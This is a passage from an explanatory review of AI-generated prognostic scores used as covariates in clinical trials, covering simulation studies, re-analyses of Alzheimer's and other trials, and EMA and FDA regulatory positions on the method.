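The small observed shift was an easy test. It moved W₁ to a different range, but W₁ had no effect on the outcome in either range, so the model had nothing new to learn. We can infer little from this result about small shifts in a covariate that affects the outcome.

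The large observed shift left only about 130 of the 4,000 historical patients with a normal curve. These patients had the values of W₁ closest to the trial's, so a tree-based model might treat trial patients like them and predict fairly well. With the large unobserved shift, the model could not identify the relevant patients. Its score was wrong about W₂, which largely cancelled out the benefit of being right about the smaller influences on the outcome.

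Coverage was close to 95% for every method. The tutorial treats this as evidence that type I error is also controlled. That is reasonable, but the simulations did not directly measure false positives for an ineffective drug, because the drug had an average effect of 0.84 in every scenario. The ANCOVA standard errors were slightly too small, which the tutorial attributes to adjusting for many covariates in a trial of 200 participants. It suggests using fewer covariates or estimating the variance by cross-validation.

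The tutorial also tested a score made of random numbers. The standard error and power were almost the same as for ANCOVA without a score. This agrees with the small loss of precision calculated earlier for a useless covariate.

### Comparison with propensity matching

The tutorial compared ANCOVA with a method that adds historical patients to the control group. A logistic regression estimates each patient's propensity score, the probability that the patient belongs to the trial rather than the historical data. Statisticians then choose historical controls whose scores match those of trial patients.

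Matching gave a small positive bias under the large observed shift, which made the drug look better than it was. In that scenario, W₁ ranged from −7 to −4 in the historical data and from −2 to 1 in the trial, so no historical patient was a close match. Matching on observed covariates cannot correct a difference in U.

The bias did not produce too many false positives, because the standard errors for matching were accurate or too large. Unobserved shifts made them much too large. These overestimates reduced power, and in some scenarios the estimated standard error was larger than in the unadjusted analysis. Adjusting for the super learner's score performed better than matching in every scenario. However, the comparison used only one simple version of matching, and a more careful version might have excluded patients who were so different.

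### Scores built within the trial

Building the score from the trial's own data avoids population mismatch. Højbjerre-Frandsen and Schuler explained why this approach is a form of TMLE and compared it with historical scores, using nearly the same simulated data as the tutorial.

Both methods start with a machine learning model, m̂(A, X), fitted to the trial using both treatment and baseline data. The average difference between its predictions for the drug, m̂(1, X), and for control, m̂(0, X), is often a biased estimate of the treatment effect. Machine learning methods usually limit overfitting by shrinking the relationships they estimate towards zero, and this can shrink the treatment effect too.

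TMLE corrects the predictions in a second step. In a trial with equal groups, it can add a constant ε to every prediction on the drug and subtract ε from every prediction on control. Suppose the drug raises the average outcome by 3 points, but the model predicts an average difference of only 2 points. Setting ε to 0.5 increases the predicted difference to 3 points. TMLE chooses ε by maximum likelihood, which here means least squares.

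Within-trial score adjustment puts the model's prediction for each patient's actual treatment into a regression:

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·m̂(A, X) + b3·X + error

T is 1 for the drug and −1 for control. This regression meets the two requirements for a TMLE correction. First, it can leave the original predictions unchanged by setting b2 to 1 and the other coefficients to 0. Second, it contains a treatment term, so least squares makes the residuals average to zero within each group. The corrected predictions for each group therefore have the same average as its actual outcomes, which removes the bias from shrinkage.

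Statisticians estimate the treatment effect from this regression by averaging the difference between its predictions for the drug and for control, as they do with generalised linear models. The coefficient b1 does not give the treatment effect, because the score itself depends on treatment. Statisticians also need to cross-fit the score.

In simulated trials of 200 patients, within-trial adjustment and standard TMLE gave similar standard errors. Neither used the historical data, so both were stable across all the shift scenarios. ANCOVA with a historical score became less precise when the covariates shifted.

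Højbjerre-Frandsen and Schuler then varied the trial size from 50 to 400 patients, with ten times as many historical patients and no shift. Above about 100 trial patients, the two methods that learned from the trial had the highest power of any practical method. In smaller trials, the historical score did as well or better.

The threshold of 100 may not apply to other trials. In these simulations the drug's effect varied between patients, which favours a model that can learn from patients on the drug. If the effect were constant, historical scores would probably remain competitive in larger trials. A mismatch between the historical and trial populations would favour within-trial scores even in smaller trials. Højbjerre-Frandsen and Schuler also ran each simulation only 250 times, so an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

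Historical scores have a practical advantage in a regulatory trial because the sponsor can specify the entire model in advance, including every parameter. If the score is instead trained on the trial's own data, the sponsor can specify in advance only the candidate models and the procedure for choosing among them.

### How much the simulations can establish

Simulations can measure error rates, which nobody can observe in a single real trial. They can also reveal small-sample problems that large-sample proofs do not cover, such as the slightly low standard errors in the tutorial and the low coverage in Seya and Taguri's small trials. But their accuracy depends on the number of repetitions. With 500 repetitions, an estimated coverage of 95% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the tutorial could not reliably distinguish a false positive rate of 5% from one of 6%.

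The size of the loss in precision is less certain than the absence of bias, because it depends on the shifts that the statisticians chose to simulate. Schuler and colleagues moved all ten covariates at once by half their range, which is a severe shift. The tutorial's small observed shift was bound to be harmless because of how the simulation was set up. Neither shift was based on measured differences between historical databases and later trials.

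Many of these statisticians also had a stake in the method. Schuler and colleagues all worked at Unlearn when they published their simulations, and most of the tutorial's authors work at Novo Nordisk, which runs trials that could use prognostic scores. This does not make the results wrong, and the tutorial's test with random numbers was demanding and has public code. But a group with no stake might have chosen harder or more realistic mismatches between the training data and the trial.

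The main simulations in the tutorial and in the papers by Schuler and colleagues and Liao and colleagues assume that the trial records every covariate the model needs. In Schuler and colleagues' linear scenario, a perfect score explains 77% of the variation in outcomes. If the trial did not measure three of the ten covariates and statisticians filled them in with averages, the same model would explain only 54%. The simulations also represent changes in care as one fixed difference applied to all the historical patients. In practice, a new therapy might reach some countries before others, or arrive halfway through the trial.

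The simulated outcomes were also unusually predictable. A perfect score in the non-linear scenario would explain almost 90% of their variation, while the deep learning score for Alzheimer's disease explained about 18%. A real score therefore has a smaller gain in precision to lose. If the reduction in variance from the Alzheimer's score shrank by the same proportion as the forest's did in the shifted scenario, it would fall from 18% to about 3%.

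## How well scores have predicted outcomes in real trials

In completed Alzheimer's trials, the correlation between prognostic scores and actual outcomes has usually been between about 0.2 and 0.45, enough to reduce the variance of the estimated treatment effect by roughly 4–20%. Researchers measure this correlation by re-analysing a completed trial, giving a model the baseline data and comparing its scores with the patients' outcomes. An estimate from before the re-analysis is available for only two trials, one of Alzheimer's disease and one of a rare movement disorder. The actual correlations were mostly close to the estimates, but both trials were too small to rule out a sizeable drop.

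### The DHA trial in Alzheimer's disease

Unlearn tested its two Alzheimer's models on the trial of docosahexaenoic acid (DHA), which assigned 238 people to the supplement and 164 to placebo. Neither model was trained on data from this trial or from the held-out patients used to estimate the expected correlations.

The EMA's file gives 95% confidence intervals for the effect of DHA on ADAS-Cog11, a test of memory and thinking, after 18 months. Without adjustment, the interval extended 2.03 points either side of the estimate. Adjusting for the random forest score reduced this to 1.96 points, and adjusting for the deep learning score reduced it to 1.88 points.

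These widths imply approximate correlations in the trial. The width is proportional to the standard error, so adjusting for the deep learning score reduced the variance to (1.88/2.03)² = 0.858 of its original value. By the 1 − R² rule, R is √0.142, or about 0.38.

| | Random forest | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in held-out patients | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Correlation assumed in planning (multiplied by 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
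| Approximate correlation in the trial | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Variance reduction implied by held-out patients | 13% | 18% |
| Variance reduction in the trial | 7% | 14% |

The deflation factor of 0.9 was about right for the deep learning model but too high for the forest. A trial planned for 80% power using the forest's deflated correlation would still have had about 78%.

Chance could explain both shortfalls. Unlearn excluded everyone who dropped out. If 30% dropped out, as it assumed when planning, about 280 people remained. A correlation estimated from 280 people has a margin of error of about 0.1, and the estimates from the 345 held-out patients are only slightly more precise. The two sets of figures also aren't quite comparable, because the held-out patients were all untreated, while the trial figures combine both groups.

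Excluding dropouts made the comparison fairer in one way, because the held-out patients also had complete 18-month outcomes. But a regulatory trial has to account for dropouts, whose outcomes may be harder to predict.

The scores helped less with a second outcome, the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), which measures how much dementia affects thinking and daily life. The deep learning score narrowed the interval from ±0.66 to ±0.64 points, and the forest's score made no visible difference. If a sponsor uses the score to shrink the trial, the estimate for CDR-SB can therefore become less precise. Unlearn repeated the analysis with the smaller samples that its planning formula recommended, 361 people for the forest and 343 for the deep learning model. The interval for ADAS-Cog11 was almost as narrow as in the full trial without adjustment, but the interval for CDR-SB was up to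 6% wider.

### Other Alzheimer's trials

AbbVie and Unlearn similarly re-analysed AWARE, a trial that assigned 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease to placebo or one of three doses of the antibody tilavonemab. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology on reduction of treatment effect* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations after 96 weeks of 0.36 for CDR-SB and 0.305 for ADAS-Cog14, a longer version of the cognitive test, after allowing for differences between the treatment groups. Squaring these correlations gives variance reductions of 13% and 9%, in line with the paper's reported reduction of about 11%.

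Published estimates of how much this would reduce sample size vary widely. Wang and colleagues put the overall reduction at 5–10%. Unlearn later said a conference presentation of the re-analysis showed reductions of 13% overall and 23% in the placebo group. Unlearn's *The scientific intelligence layer for clinical development* gives 17% and 25%. The figures may differ because they are based on different outcomes, versions of the model or methods of analysis.

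Some of the larger numbers also come from counting only placebo patients. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and a score reduces the variance by a fraction r. The sponsor can remove a fraction r of all participants and keep the same power, or leave the treated group alone and remove a larger fraction of the controls:

2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.36 gives r = 0.13, so the sponsor could enrol either 13% fewer people overall or 23% fewer controls. These figures match those from the conference. Enrolling fewer controls spares more people from placebo, but it reduces total enrolment by 11.5% rather than 13%. In a trial with four equal groups, such as AWARE, the reduction would be about 6%.

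Unlearn has said that its scores supported reductions of "up to 33%" in control groups. Starting from two equal groups, a 33% reduction would require a variance reduction of about 20% and a correlation of 0.44 between score and outcome, which is near the top of the range in completed trials.

Johnson & Johnson and Unlearn re-analysed three phase III trials of mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease, using scores from a deep learning model trained on nearly 7,000 people. Yakubu, Bogert and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating randomized clinical trials in Alzheimer’s Disease using generative machine learning model*, found that adding the score to each trial's standard adjustment reduced the variance by a further 5–10%, equivalent to 7–17% fewer placebo patients. They advise sponsors to use independent validation studies to estimate any reduction in sample size before making a trial smaller.

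Biogen built its own score and found a larger gain, but most of that gain came from a much simpler covariate. The company trained models on about 1,550 people with mild disease, drawn from three observational studies and the placebo groups of three of its trials. It then tested the models on TANGO, a separate trial with 650 participants, by predicting the change in CDR-SB over 18 months. *Prognostic Adjustment & Other Digital Twin Methods for Improving Trial Efficiency* (Brown, 2026) reports the savings beyond TANGO's original adjustment.

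| Covariate added | Further reduction in sample size | Power of a trial that would otherwise have 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ADAS-Cog | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| LASSO score | 18.6% | 87.4% |
| Ensemble score | 19.7% | 87.9% |

LASSO is a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, and the ensemble combines six models, including a random forest. Baseline ADAS-Cog is a single test result that Biogen's trials had not traditionally adjusted for. Adjusting for it requires no historical data, yet it achieved almost three-quarters of the ensemble's saving. A large neural network did worse than the simpler models.

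Academic work also suggests that complex models are unnecessary. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (2026), a review, describes a generative model's predictions of individual patients' decline as modest and puts the savings in sponsors' re-analyses at roughly 9–15%. It reports that an independent method based on similar past patients saved about as much. *A digital twin methodology using real patient data for sample size reduction* describes one such method, which searches a database for real people who resemble each trial participant.

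Unlearn's results for TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, a large trial of the Alzheimer's drug donanemab, are a projection that did not use data from the trial's own participants. In *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups*, Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues (2025) selected people from Unlearn's database who met the trial's entry criteria, randomly assigned them to two groups and added an artificial treatment effect based on the published results. They concluded that the trial could have enrolled up to 24% fewer controls.

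By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which is plausible given the results from AWARE. But the simulation could not show whether the people who joined the trial differed from those in Unlearn's database. The projection would also be optimistic if the model had trained on any of the people selected for the simulation.

### A rare movement disorder

Spinocerebellar ataxia type 2 (SCA2) is an inherited disease that gradually destroys coordination. In the French ATRIL trial, 22 patients took riluzole for a year and 23 took placebo. In *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients*, Tran, Poulet and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 218 people in European and American studies of the disease's natural course, then predicted how much each ATRIL patient's ataxia score would change.

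They took care to estimate the expected correlation under realistic conditions. In cross-validation, they kept two visits about a year apart for each patient, treated earlier visits as medical history and discarded later ones. This reproduced the information a model would have at the start of ATRIL. Converting their R² values to correlations gives:

| Model inputs | Expected R | R in ATRIL, with earlier visits | R in ATRIL, baseline visit only |
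|---|---|---|---|
| Total ataxia score | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Ataxia score and other neurological signs | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Separate items of the ataxia scale | 0.29 | – | 0.36 |

The close match in the first two rows is encouraging but partly luck. With 45 patients, an observed correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6. The training data and the trial also had more in common than usual. Some people had taken part in both, and Tran and colleagues had to remove them from the training data.

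The last column shows how much a score can depend on the information a trial collects. The first two models needed earlier visits to tell whether a patient was declining quickly or slowly, and without them their scores were almost useless. Such a model, if validated on patients with long medical records, could perform much worse in a trial that recruited newly diagnosed people.

Adjusting for the score from the first model narrowed the confidence interval by 8.0% compared with no adjustment, and by 5.4% compared with a method that used only ATRIL's own data, including the baseline ataxia score. In the best case, adjustment reduced the required sample size by 14.5%. This is only about six people, though recruiting six more patients with a rare disease can take a long time.

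### A diabetes model tested on a separate trial

Novo Nordisk had data from 16 earlier diabetes trials when it planned a new insulin trial. According to the tutorial by Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues, the company's statisticians trained a model on 15 of those trials and tested it on the sixteenth, in which 504 people had received the existing daily insulin. The outcome was the change over 40 weeks in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

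The model's typical error rose from 0.87 percentage points in the training data to 1.08 in the test trial, which the tutorial attributes to some overfitting. But the test error was about as large as the outcome's standard deviation in that trial (about 1.07), so the raw predictions were no more accurate than predicting the average change for everyone.

The score was nevertheless useful as a covariate. Baseline HbA1c alone explained 30% of the variation in outcomes in the test trial, and adding the score raised this to 44%. The residual standard deviation was about 0.80, smaller than the model's error in its training data. The predictions must therefore have been wrong mainly in their average level or scale, which ANCOVA corrects.

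Missing data may have contributed to the gap between the two error figures. Most of the 15 training trials had ended by week 30, so the statisticians had to estimate many of the 40-week outcomes from earlier measurements. Estimated outcomes vary less than real ones, which would make the model look more accurate on its training data than it was.

The new trial would need 474 participants for 90% power if its analysis adjusted only for baseline HbA1c. Also adjusting for the score would lower this to 374, or to 434 if the planners multiplied the score's correlation with the outcome by 0.8. Novo Nordisk wanted to enrol 40 fewer participants, and the more cautious calculation met that target.

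This was a planning exercise, so it cannot show what correlation the new trial achieved. It also compared the score with only a single covariate, which favours the score. The best model was LASSO, a linear method, so much of its advantage may come from including more baseline measurements. Liao and colleagues' result with a linear score, described earlier, also suggests this.

### Predictions for treated patients

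DHA, riluzole and tilavonemab all failed to show a benefit in the trials above, so treated patients probably fared much as they would have on control. This makes the trials a relatively easy test of a prognostic score.

In the Hippocampus Study, donepezil slowed shrinkage of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. In *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials*, Poulet, Tran and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the trial's data from 89 patients on placebo and 78 on donepezil. They had trained three kinds of model on data from 730 people with Alzheimer's disease in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running observational study.

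For the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test, the correlation between the best model's predictions and the actual outcomes was 0.625 in the placebo group and 0.125 in the donepezil group. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Patients may have responded to the drug to different degrees, which the model could not predict. The trial of insulin and liraglutide described earlier had a smaller gap in the same direction.

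A planner who knew only the correlation in untreated patients would have expected the variance to fall by 39%, but it fell by about 15%. Cutting the sample by 39% would have left a trial designed for 80% power with about 66%.

This pattern did not hold for every outcome. For the volume of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, the correlations were 0.337 on placebo and 0.375 on donepezil, and the variance fell by about 10%. None of the models gave a useful prediction of the trial's primary outcome, the volume of the hippocampus. Poulet and colleagues explain that measurement error in brain scans is much larger than the changes over a year. They also had only one visit per patient, which makes it hard to tell who will decline quickly and who will decline slowly.

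### When a model fails in a new trial

The models in these re-analyses kept at least some of their predictive value in new trials, but models for other diseases have lost all of it. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud and colleagues studied five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their models predicted patients' outcomes accurately within the trial used to develop them but did no better than chance in the other trials. Developing the models on combined data from several trials did not improve predictions for a trial left out of that data.

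A prognostic score that predicted outcomes this poorly would not bias the trial, but the trial would have less power than planned if the sponsor had relied on the score to enrol fewer patients.

One possible cause is that a model overfits the few hundred patients in one trial, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because pooling the trials should have reduced overfitting. Trials may also recruit people at different stages of illness, or their staff may rate symptoms differently. The baseline data may omit things that strongly affect recovery, such as family support and whether patients take their medication.

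Unlike most prognostic scores, the schizophrenia models predicted short-term outcomes in people taking a drug. An Alzheimer's score usually predicts gradual decline without effective treatment. Alzheimer's disease has other advantages. Unlearn told the EMA that it chose the disease partly because placebo data were available from more than 150 randomised trials, and because standard care and trial outcome measures had barely changed in 17 years.

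Outcomes among control patients in Alzheimer's trials may not remain stable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital twins techniques in the design of Alzheimer’s disease clinical trials* that the approval of drugs targeting amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, has made giving patients a placebo controversial. Re-analyses of trials that finished before these drugs were available cannot show how well a score would predict outcomes if more control patients took the drugs and their outcomes changed as a result.

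Brown expects models to transfer less well in rarer diseases, where patients vary more and past studies may not have measured the outcome of interest. In these cases, Brown suggests using simple models or even single covariates, which need less data.

### The limits of re-analysis

The true effect of the drug in a completed trial is unknown, so a re-analysis cannot show whether adjustment moved the estimate closer to it. In the DHA trial, adjusting for the deep learning score moved the estimated effect from −0.10 to 0.28 points. Given how much the score reduced the variance, chance imbalances would typically move the estimate by about 0.4 points in either direction, so this change was unremarkable.

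A single trial cannot measure a false positive rate. Researchers with enough placebo patients could estimate it by repeatedly dividing them at random into two groups and comparing the groups. The true difference would be zero, so every significant result would be a false positive.

Re-analyses are better suited to measuring the correlation between scores and outcomes, because they need only those two sets of data. However, the published correlations may not be typical, because a company has less reason to publicise a trial in which its score did not help. Poulet and colleagues, who tried three models on four outcomes, and Tran and colleagues, who tried five models, reported their weak results as well as their strong ones.

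Reporting only the best results can make a score look much more predictive than it is, even if every analysis is sound. Suppose a score has a true correlation of 0.3 and a company tests it in ten trials of 300 people. By chance, the highest of the ten estimates would be about 0.38 on average. A company that quoted only this result would claim a variance reduction of about 14% instead of 9%. Phrases such as "up to 33%" have the same problem because they describe the best case.

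Developers who fix a model in advance, as Unlearn says it did for AWARE, cannot tune it to the trial, but they can still choose which trials, outcomes and comparisons to emphasise.

Many of the people who produced this evidence have a financial interest in it. Unlearn employees co-wrote the AWARE and Johnson & Johnson re-analyses and wrote the TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 simulation without outside co-authors. Brown works for Biogen and owns its stock, but Biogen built its score for its own trials, so the company has less reason to exaggerate the benefit of a complex model. The university researchers who re-analysed ATRIL and the Hippocampus Study found overall variance reductions similar to those in the companies' studies, which makes it less likely that financial interest explains the results.

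### Trials that planned to use a score from the start

A stronger test would be a randomised trial whose sponsor specified an AI-generated score in the primary analysis, stated the expected correlation between the score and the outcome, and then reported the observed correlation. None of the re-analyses above meets this standard, and published results from such trials appear to be rare or nonexistent.

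On its website, under the slogan "Proven in trials", Unlearn highlights examples including AbbVie's retrospective analysis and an open-label study by ProJenX, which is developing a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A ProJenX executive describes the digital twins in that study as "built-in placebo controls". This is the riskier use described earlier, in which predictions replace control patients.

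In 2025, Unlearn reported positive feedback from the FDA on a phase 2b/3 trial, due to start that year, that would use its digital twins. Such a trial can compare the expected correlation between scores and outcomes with the actual one, using a model fixed before anyone knew the patients' outcomes.

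## What regulators have accepted and what they have questioned

European and US regulators accept a prognostic score as a covariate if the sponsor builds it from independent data and finalises it before the trial. Neither the EMA nor the FDA has endorsed a procedure for building the underlying model, and both are cautious about using a score to justify a smaller trial. Some European regulators also object to covariates that nobody can interpret.

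### What the EMA qualified

A qualification opinion is the EMA's formal view on whether a method is acceptable for a stated use in drug development. The agency's committee for human medicines adopted one on PROCOVA in September 2022. The EMA accepted PROCOVA as a form of ANCOVA that can serve as the primary analysis, which decides whether a trial has succeeded. This acceptance covers phase 2 and 3 randomised trials with continuous outcomes, analysed by linear regression without interaction terms.

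The EMA declined to qualify any procedure for PROCOVA's first step, training and evaluating the model. Unlearn had left the choice of model out of its request, and the agency had seen results only from specific settings. The agency declined to say how well such models predict in general, or whether they would allow worthwhile reductions in sample size in other diseases. It added that the three steps depend on one another, so a sponsor still has to show that its model suits its trial.

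Sponsors must also justify the score's advantage over ordinary ANCOVA, which can be much smaller than its advantage over no adjustment. In the Alzheimer's training data described earlier, the random forest's score would reduce the required sample size by 19% compared with no adjustment, but by about 5% compared with adjusting for one component of a baseline test. The EMA notes that if only a few covariates matter, including them separately may make the results easier to interpret.

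The EMA published outside comments on its draft, with replies, in *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022). The International Society for Clinical Biostatistics complained that the draft "reads like marketing" and did not clearly distinguish the agency from Unlearn. In response, the EMA separated the company's text from its own and added that it did not intend to single out any method as "the" one to use.

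The drug company MSD worried that a sponsor could build many models and keep whichever gave the best result. The EMA replied that sponsors must specify the score in advance, which prevents this if they fix the model before anyone sees the trial's outcomes.

MSD also cited research showing that developers can hide a mechanism in a model that lets someone change its prediction by slightly altering the input. The EMA acknowledged the problem but considered model development outside the scope of its opinion. To favour the drug, someone would have to alter the baseline data after learning the treatment assignments, because the model has no access to them. Altering the data in this way could also bias an ordinary ANCOVA. Calculating and locking the scores before randomisation would rule out this manipulation of the scores.

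### Covariates that are already inside the score

Many trials stratify their randomisation by randomising patients separately within groups, such as mild and severe disease, to keep the treatment arms balanced. Statisticians then usually include the stratification factors in the regression. The factors that best predict the outcome are natural choices both for stratification and as inputs to a prognostic model, so the same information may enter the regression twice.

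Statisticians call this overlap multicollinearity. If disease severity and the score have a correlation of 0.9, their separate effects are hard to estimate, and the standard error of the severity coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The EMA said the consequences for PROCOVA were not fully understood and asked for more research. It suggested that developers could explore leaving the stratification factors out of the prognostic model.

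Because of randomisation, the overlap only slightly reduces the precision of the treatment estimate. Leaving severity out of the model could reduce it more. For example, if age predicts outcomes mainly in people with severe disease, a model without data on severity cannot learn this.

### Why regulators hesitate over smaller trials

The EMA accepts in principle that a sponsor may enrol fewer patients because it will adjust for a prognostic score. It requires that the sample size calculation allow for uncertainty in its assumptions and that the trial still be large enough for its other purposes.

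The EMA was not fully satisfied that Unlearn's own example met the first condition. The company had multiplied the expected correlation by 0.9 without giving a clear rationale. The agency thought it more informative to calculate how power would change under a range of assumptions. It also said that excluding patients who dropped out, as Unlearn had done in its re-analysis of the DHA trial, would not be acceptable for regulatory purposes.

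The second condition matters because a score improves precision only for outcomes it predicts, so it does not help a trial detect other outcomes, such as side effects. Suppose a serious side effect affects 1 in 100 people who take a drug. A trial with 200 people on the drug has an 87% chance of seeing at least one case, while a trial with 150 has a 78% chance. A sponsor could avoid this by enrolling fewer patients only in the control group, but it would then have less evidence of how often the side effect occurs without the drug.

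A smaller sample can also make estimates for secondary endpoints and subgroups less precise. With a quarter fewer patients, the standard error rises by about 15% for an outcome that the score does not predict, or in a subgroup where the score has no predictive value. The dementia rating in the DHA re-analysis had a milder version of this problem.

The EMA also found a problem with how Unlearn proposed to set the sample size for trials with co-primary endpoints, which are outcomes that must all show a benefit for the trial to succeed. Unlearn had proposed calculating a sample size for each endpoint and using the largest. But if a trial has 80% power for each of two endpoints, its chance of succeeding on both is 64% when the results are independent and about 69% when their correlation is 0.5.

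To have an 80% chance of succeeding on both of two independent endpoints, the trial needs about 89% power for each, which takes roughly 31% more patients than 80% power would. That increase is larger than the 18% reduction expected from the deep learning score for Alzheimer's disease. The EMA therefore wants sponsors to base the sample size on the probability of succeeding on every co-primary endpoint.

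### The FDA's guidance and its letter to Unlearn

The FDA's 2023 guidance on covariate adjustment allows sponsors to adjust for baseline covariates if they specify the procedure before unblinding, and says they may use earlier studies to "form prognostic indices". It does not mention PROCOVA, and the FDA says it does not address machine learning methods for covariate adjustment. The guidance therefore covers the final regression in PROCOVA, but may not cover a score from a neural network.

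The guidance is not binding and differs from the EMA's position in several ways. The table's EMA column combines the PROCOVA opinion with the agency's 2015 guideline on baseline covariates.

| Issue | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Types of outcome | PROCOVA opinion covers only continuous outcomes | Guidance also covers binary, count and time-to-event outcomes |
| Treatment-by-covariate interactions in the primary analysis | Should not be included | Allowed, if the analysis still estimates the average effect |
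| Closely related covariates | May reduce precision | Acceptable, although less closely related covariates generally help more |
| Sample size | May be smaller if the assumptions are cautious | May allow for adjustment, but ignoring it is often more conservative |

The FDA's view of PROCOVA itself is known from a letter that Unlearn published. The company had asked to enter ISTAND, an FDA pilot programme for new drug development tools. According to Fisher, the agency declined because its existing guidance covered the method. PROCOVA therefore did not receive an FDA qualification comparable to the EMA's.

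Unlearn presented the letter as confirmation that PROCOVA is acceptable under current guidance. The FDA's comments, as Fisher reproduces them, broadly support this but are more guarded. The FDA wrote that PROCOVA "does not appear to deviate from our guidance" and that sponsors should direct future requests about particular products or trials to the relevant review division. It also described calculating the sample size without adjustment as usually good practice. The letter therefore supports using a score in the analysis more clearly than using it to reduce a trial's sample size.

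### Newer guidance on AI

In January 2025 the FDA published a broader draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It applies to AI models that produce information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its listed examples don't include covariate adjustment, but its scope seems broad enough to cover a prognostic score used in a trial's primary analysis.

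The draft sets out seven steps for establishing that a model is credible. A sponsor defines the question and the model's role, assesses the model's risk, plans tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much influence the model has compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be.

In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model has a lot of influence and a mistake would be serious, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A mistake would still be serious, but the model has less influence, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

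By this logic, a score used only for adjustment might be medium-risk, because approving an ineffective drug would be serious but the evidence comes mainly from randomised patients' observed outcomes. A model that replaced the control group would have far more influence and would probably be high-risk. A score used to reduce the sample size might fall in between, since overestimating its correlation with the outcome could leave the trial too small to detect a real benefit.

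The draft does not appear to have been finalised by early December 2026. FDA still called it a draft on its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page in June, and Drug Discovery News listed it as awaiting finalisation in a July table. The drug centre added an AI item to its agenda for new and revised drafts that month, but *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the item concerns software assurance in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

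Staff changes have made the timing harder to predict. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left. A final version may also have a different title, because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the FDA has begun to do so (FDA, 2026).

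In January 2026 the EMA and FDA jointly issued ten principles for using AI in drug development. They include judging AI by its risk throughout a product's life and following current technical standards (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). These principles of good practice are general enough to apply to a prognostic model, but they do not replace the EMA's more specific advice on covariates. When commenters asked the EMA in 2022 to update its 2015 guideline, it agreed that an update was appropriate but called it a separate project.

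### The meeting in May 2026

Regulatory acceptance has not led to wide use. In September 2025, three years after the EMA's opinion, two Bayer statisticians were still asking regulators whether score adjustment was acceptable for the main analyses of pivotal trials, which support a drug's approval. Their paper, *Acceptability of prognostic score covariate adjustment and Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (TMLE)* (Ratitch and Farjat, 2025), described the method as statistically sound but apparently underused.

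On 19 May 2026, two statisticians from the European medicines regulatory network met twelve from EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical industry statisticians. According to EFSPI's published minutes (2026), the regulators said they received few submissions that combined several measurements into a single "super-covariate", and not many that used machine learning.

The regulators called such covariates problematic because they are "not interpretable", and worried that each company would invent its own. They were also somewhat sceptical that covariates should be used to reduce sample sizes at all, citing safety, secondary endpoints and subgroups. That scepticism goes further than the 2022 opinion, which allowed a reduction under conditions. However, the minutes summarise a discussion and do not change the EMA's formal position.

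The regulators' difficulty is partly practical. They told EFSPI that assessors work case by case and in writing, and need enough information to explain and defend an unfamiliar method to their colleagues. A neural network's score is harder to explain than age or disease severity, and assessors gain little experience with such scores if few companies submit them.

The regulators also suggested that a strong covariate effect might mean the drug works differently in different subgroups. This does not follow for a continuous outcome, because a baseline test can strongly predict decline even if a drug reduces everyone's decline by 3 points. It is more plausible for yes-or-no outcomes, because a drug that halves the odds of a relapse lowers a 50% risk by about 17 percentage points but a 10% risk by only about 5. Such differences are worth examining, but they would exist whether or not the analysis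 included a score.

### Does a score need to be interpretable?

EFSPI replied that it is unclear why a score must be interpretable if its only purpose is to improve precision. This argument is strong for a continuous outcome analysed with ANCOVA, because the treatment coefficient estimates the same average effect regardless of which score is used or what it means.

Andreas Brandt, a statistician at Germany's drug regulator, reached a similar view while speaking in a personal capacity. In *Covariate adjustment* (2023), he summed up scores in linear models as "Potential benefits, not much harm?" But he thought scores inadvisable in ordinary logistic and Cox regressions. These models estimate the effect among patients with the same covariate values, and nobody can say which patients those are without understanding the score.

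The methods described earlier for estimating marginal effects avoid this difficulty because they average over the whole trial population. Brandt responds that wanting to use a score is not a good enough reason to choose a particular treatment effect. A sponsor should first decide which effect matters to doctors and patients, then check whether a score can help estimate it.

Brandt also described a hypothetical case in which a sponsor adjusts the analysis of its only pivotal trial for a score from a black-box model that nobody has tested on external data. The estimated effect is clinically relevant with the adjustment (p = 0.01) but borderline without it (p = 0.08). The sponsor argues that the adjusted result estimates what an individual patient could expect, and that a poor score is a risk only to the sponsor.

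The first argument is wrong if the analysis is an ANCOVA, because ANCOVA estimates an average effect. The second argument is largely right about false positives, provided that the sponsor fixed the model and the analysis in advance. However, it does not address the burden on participants if a poor score leaves the trial too small to give an answer.

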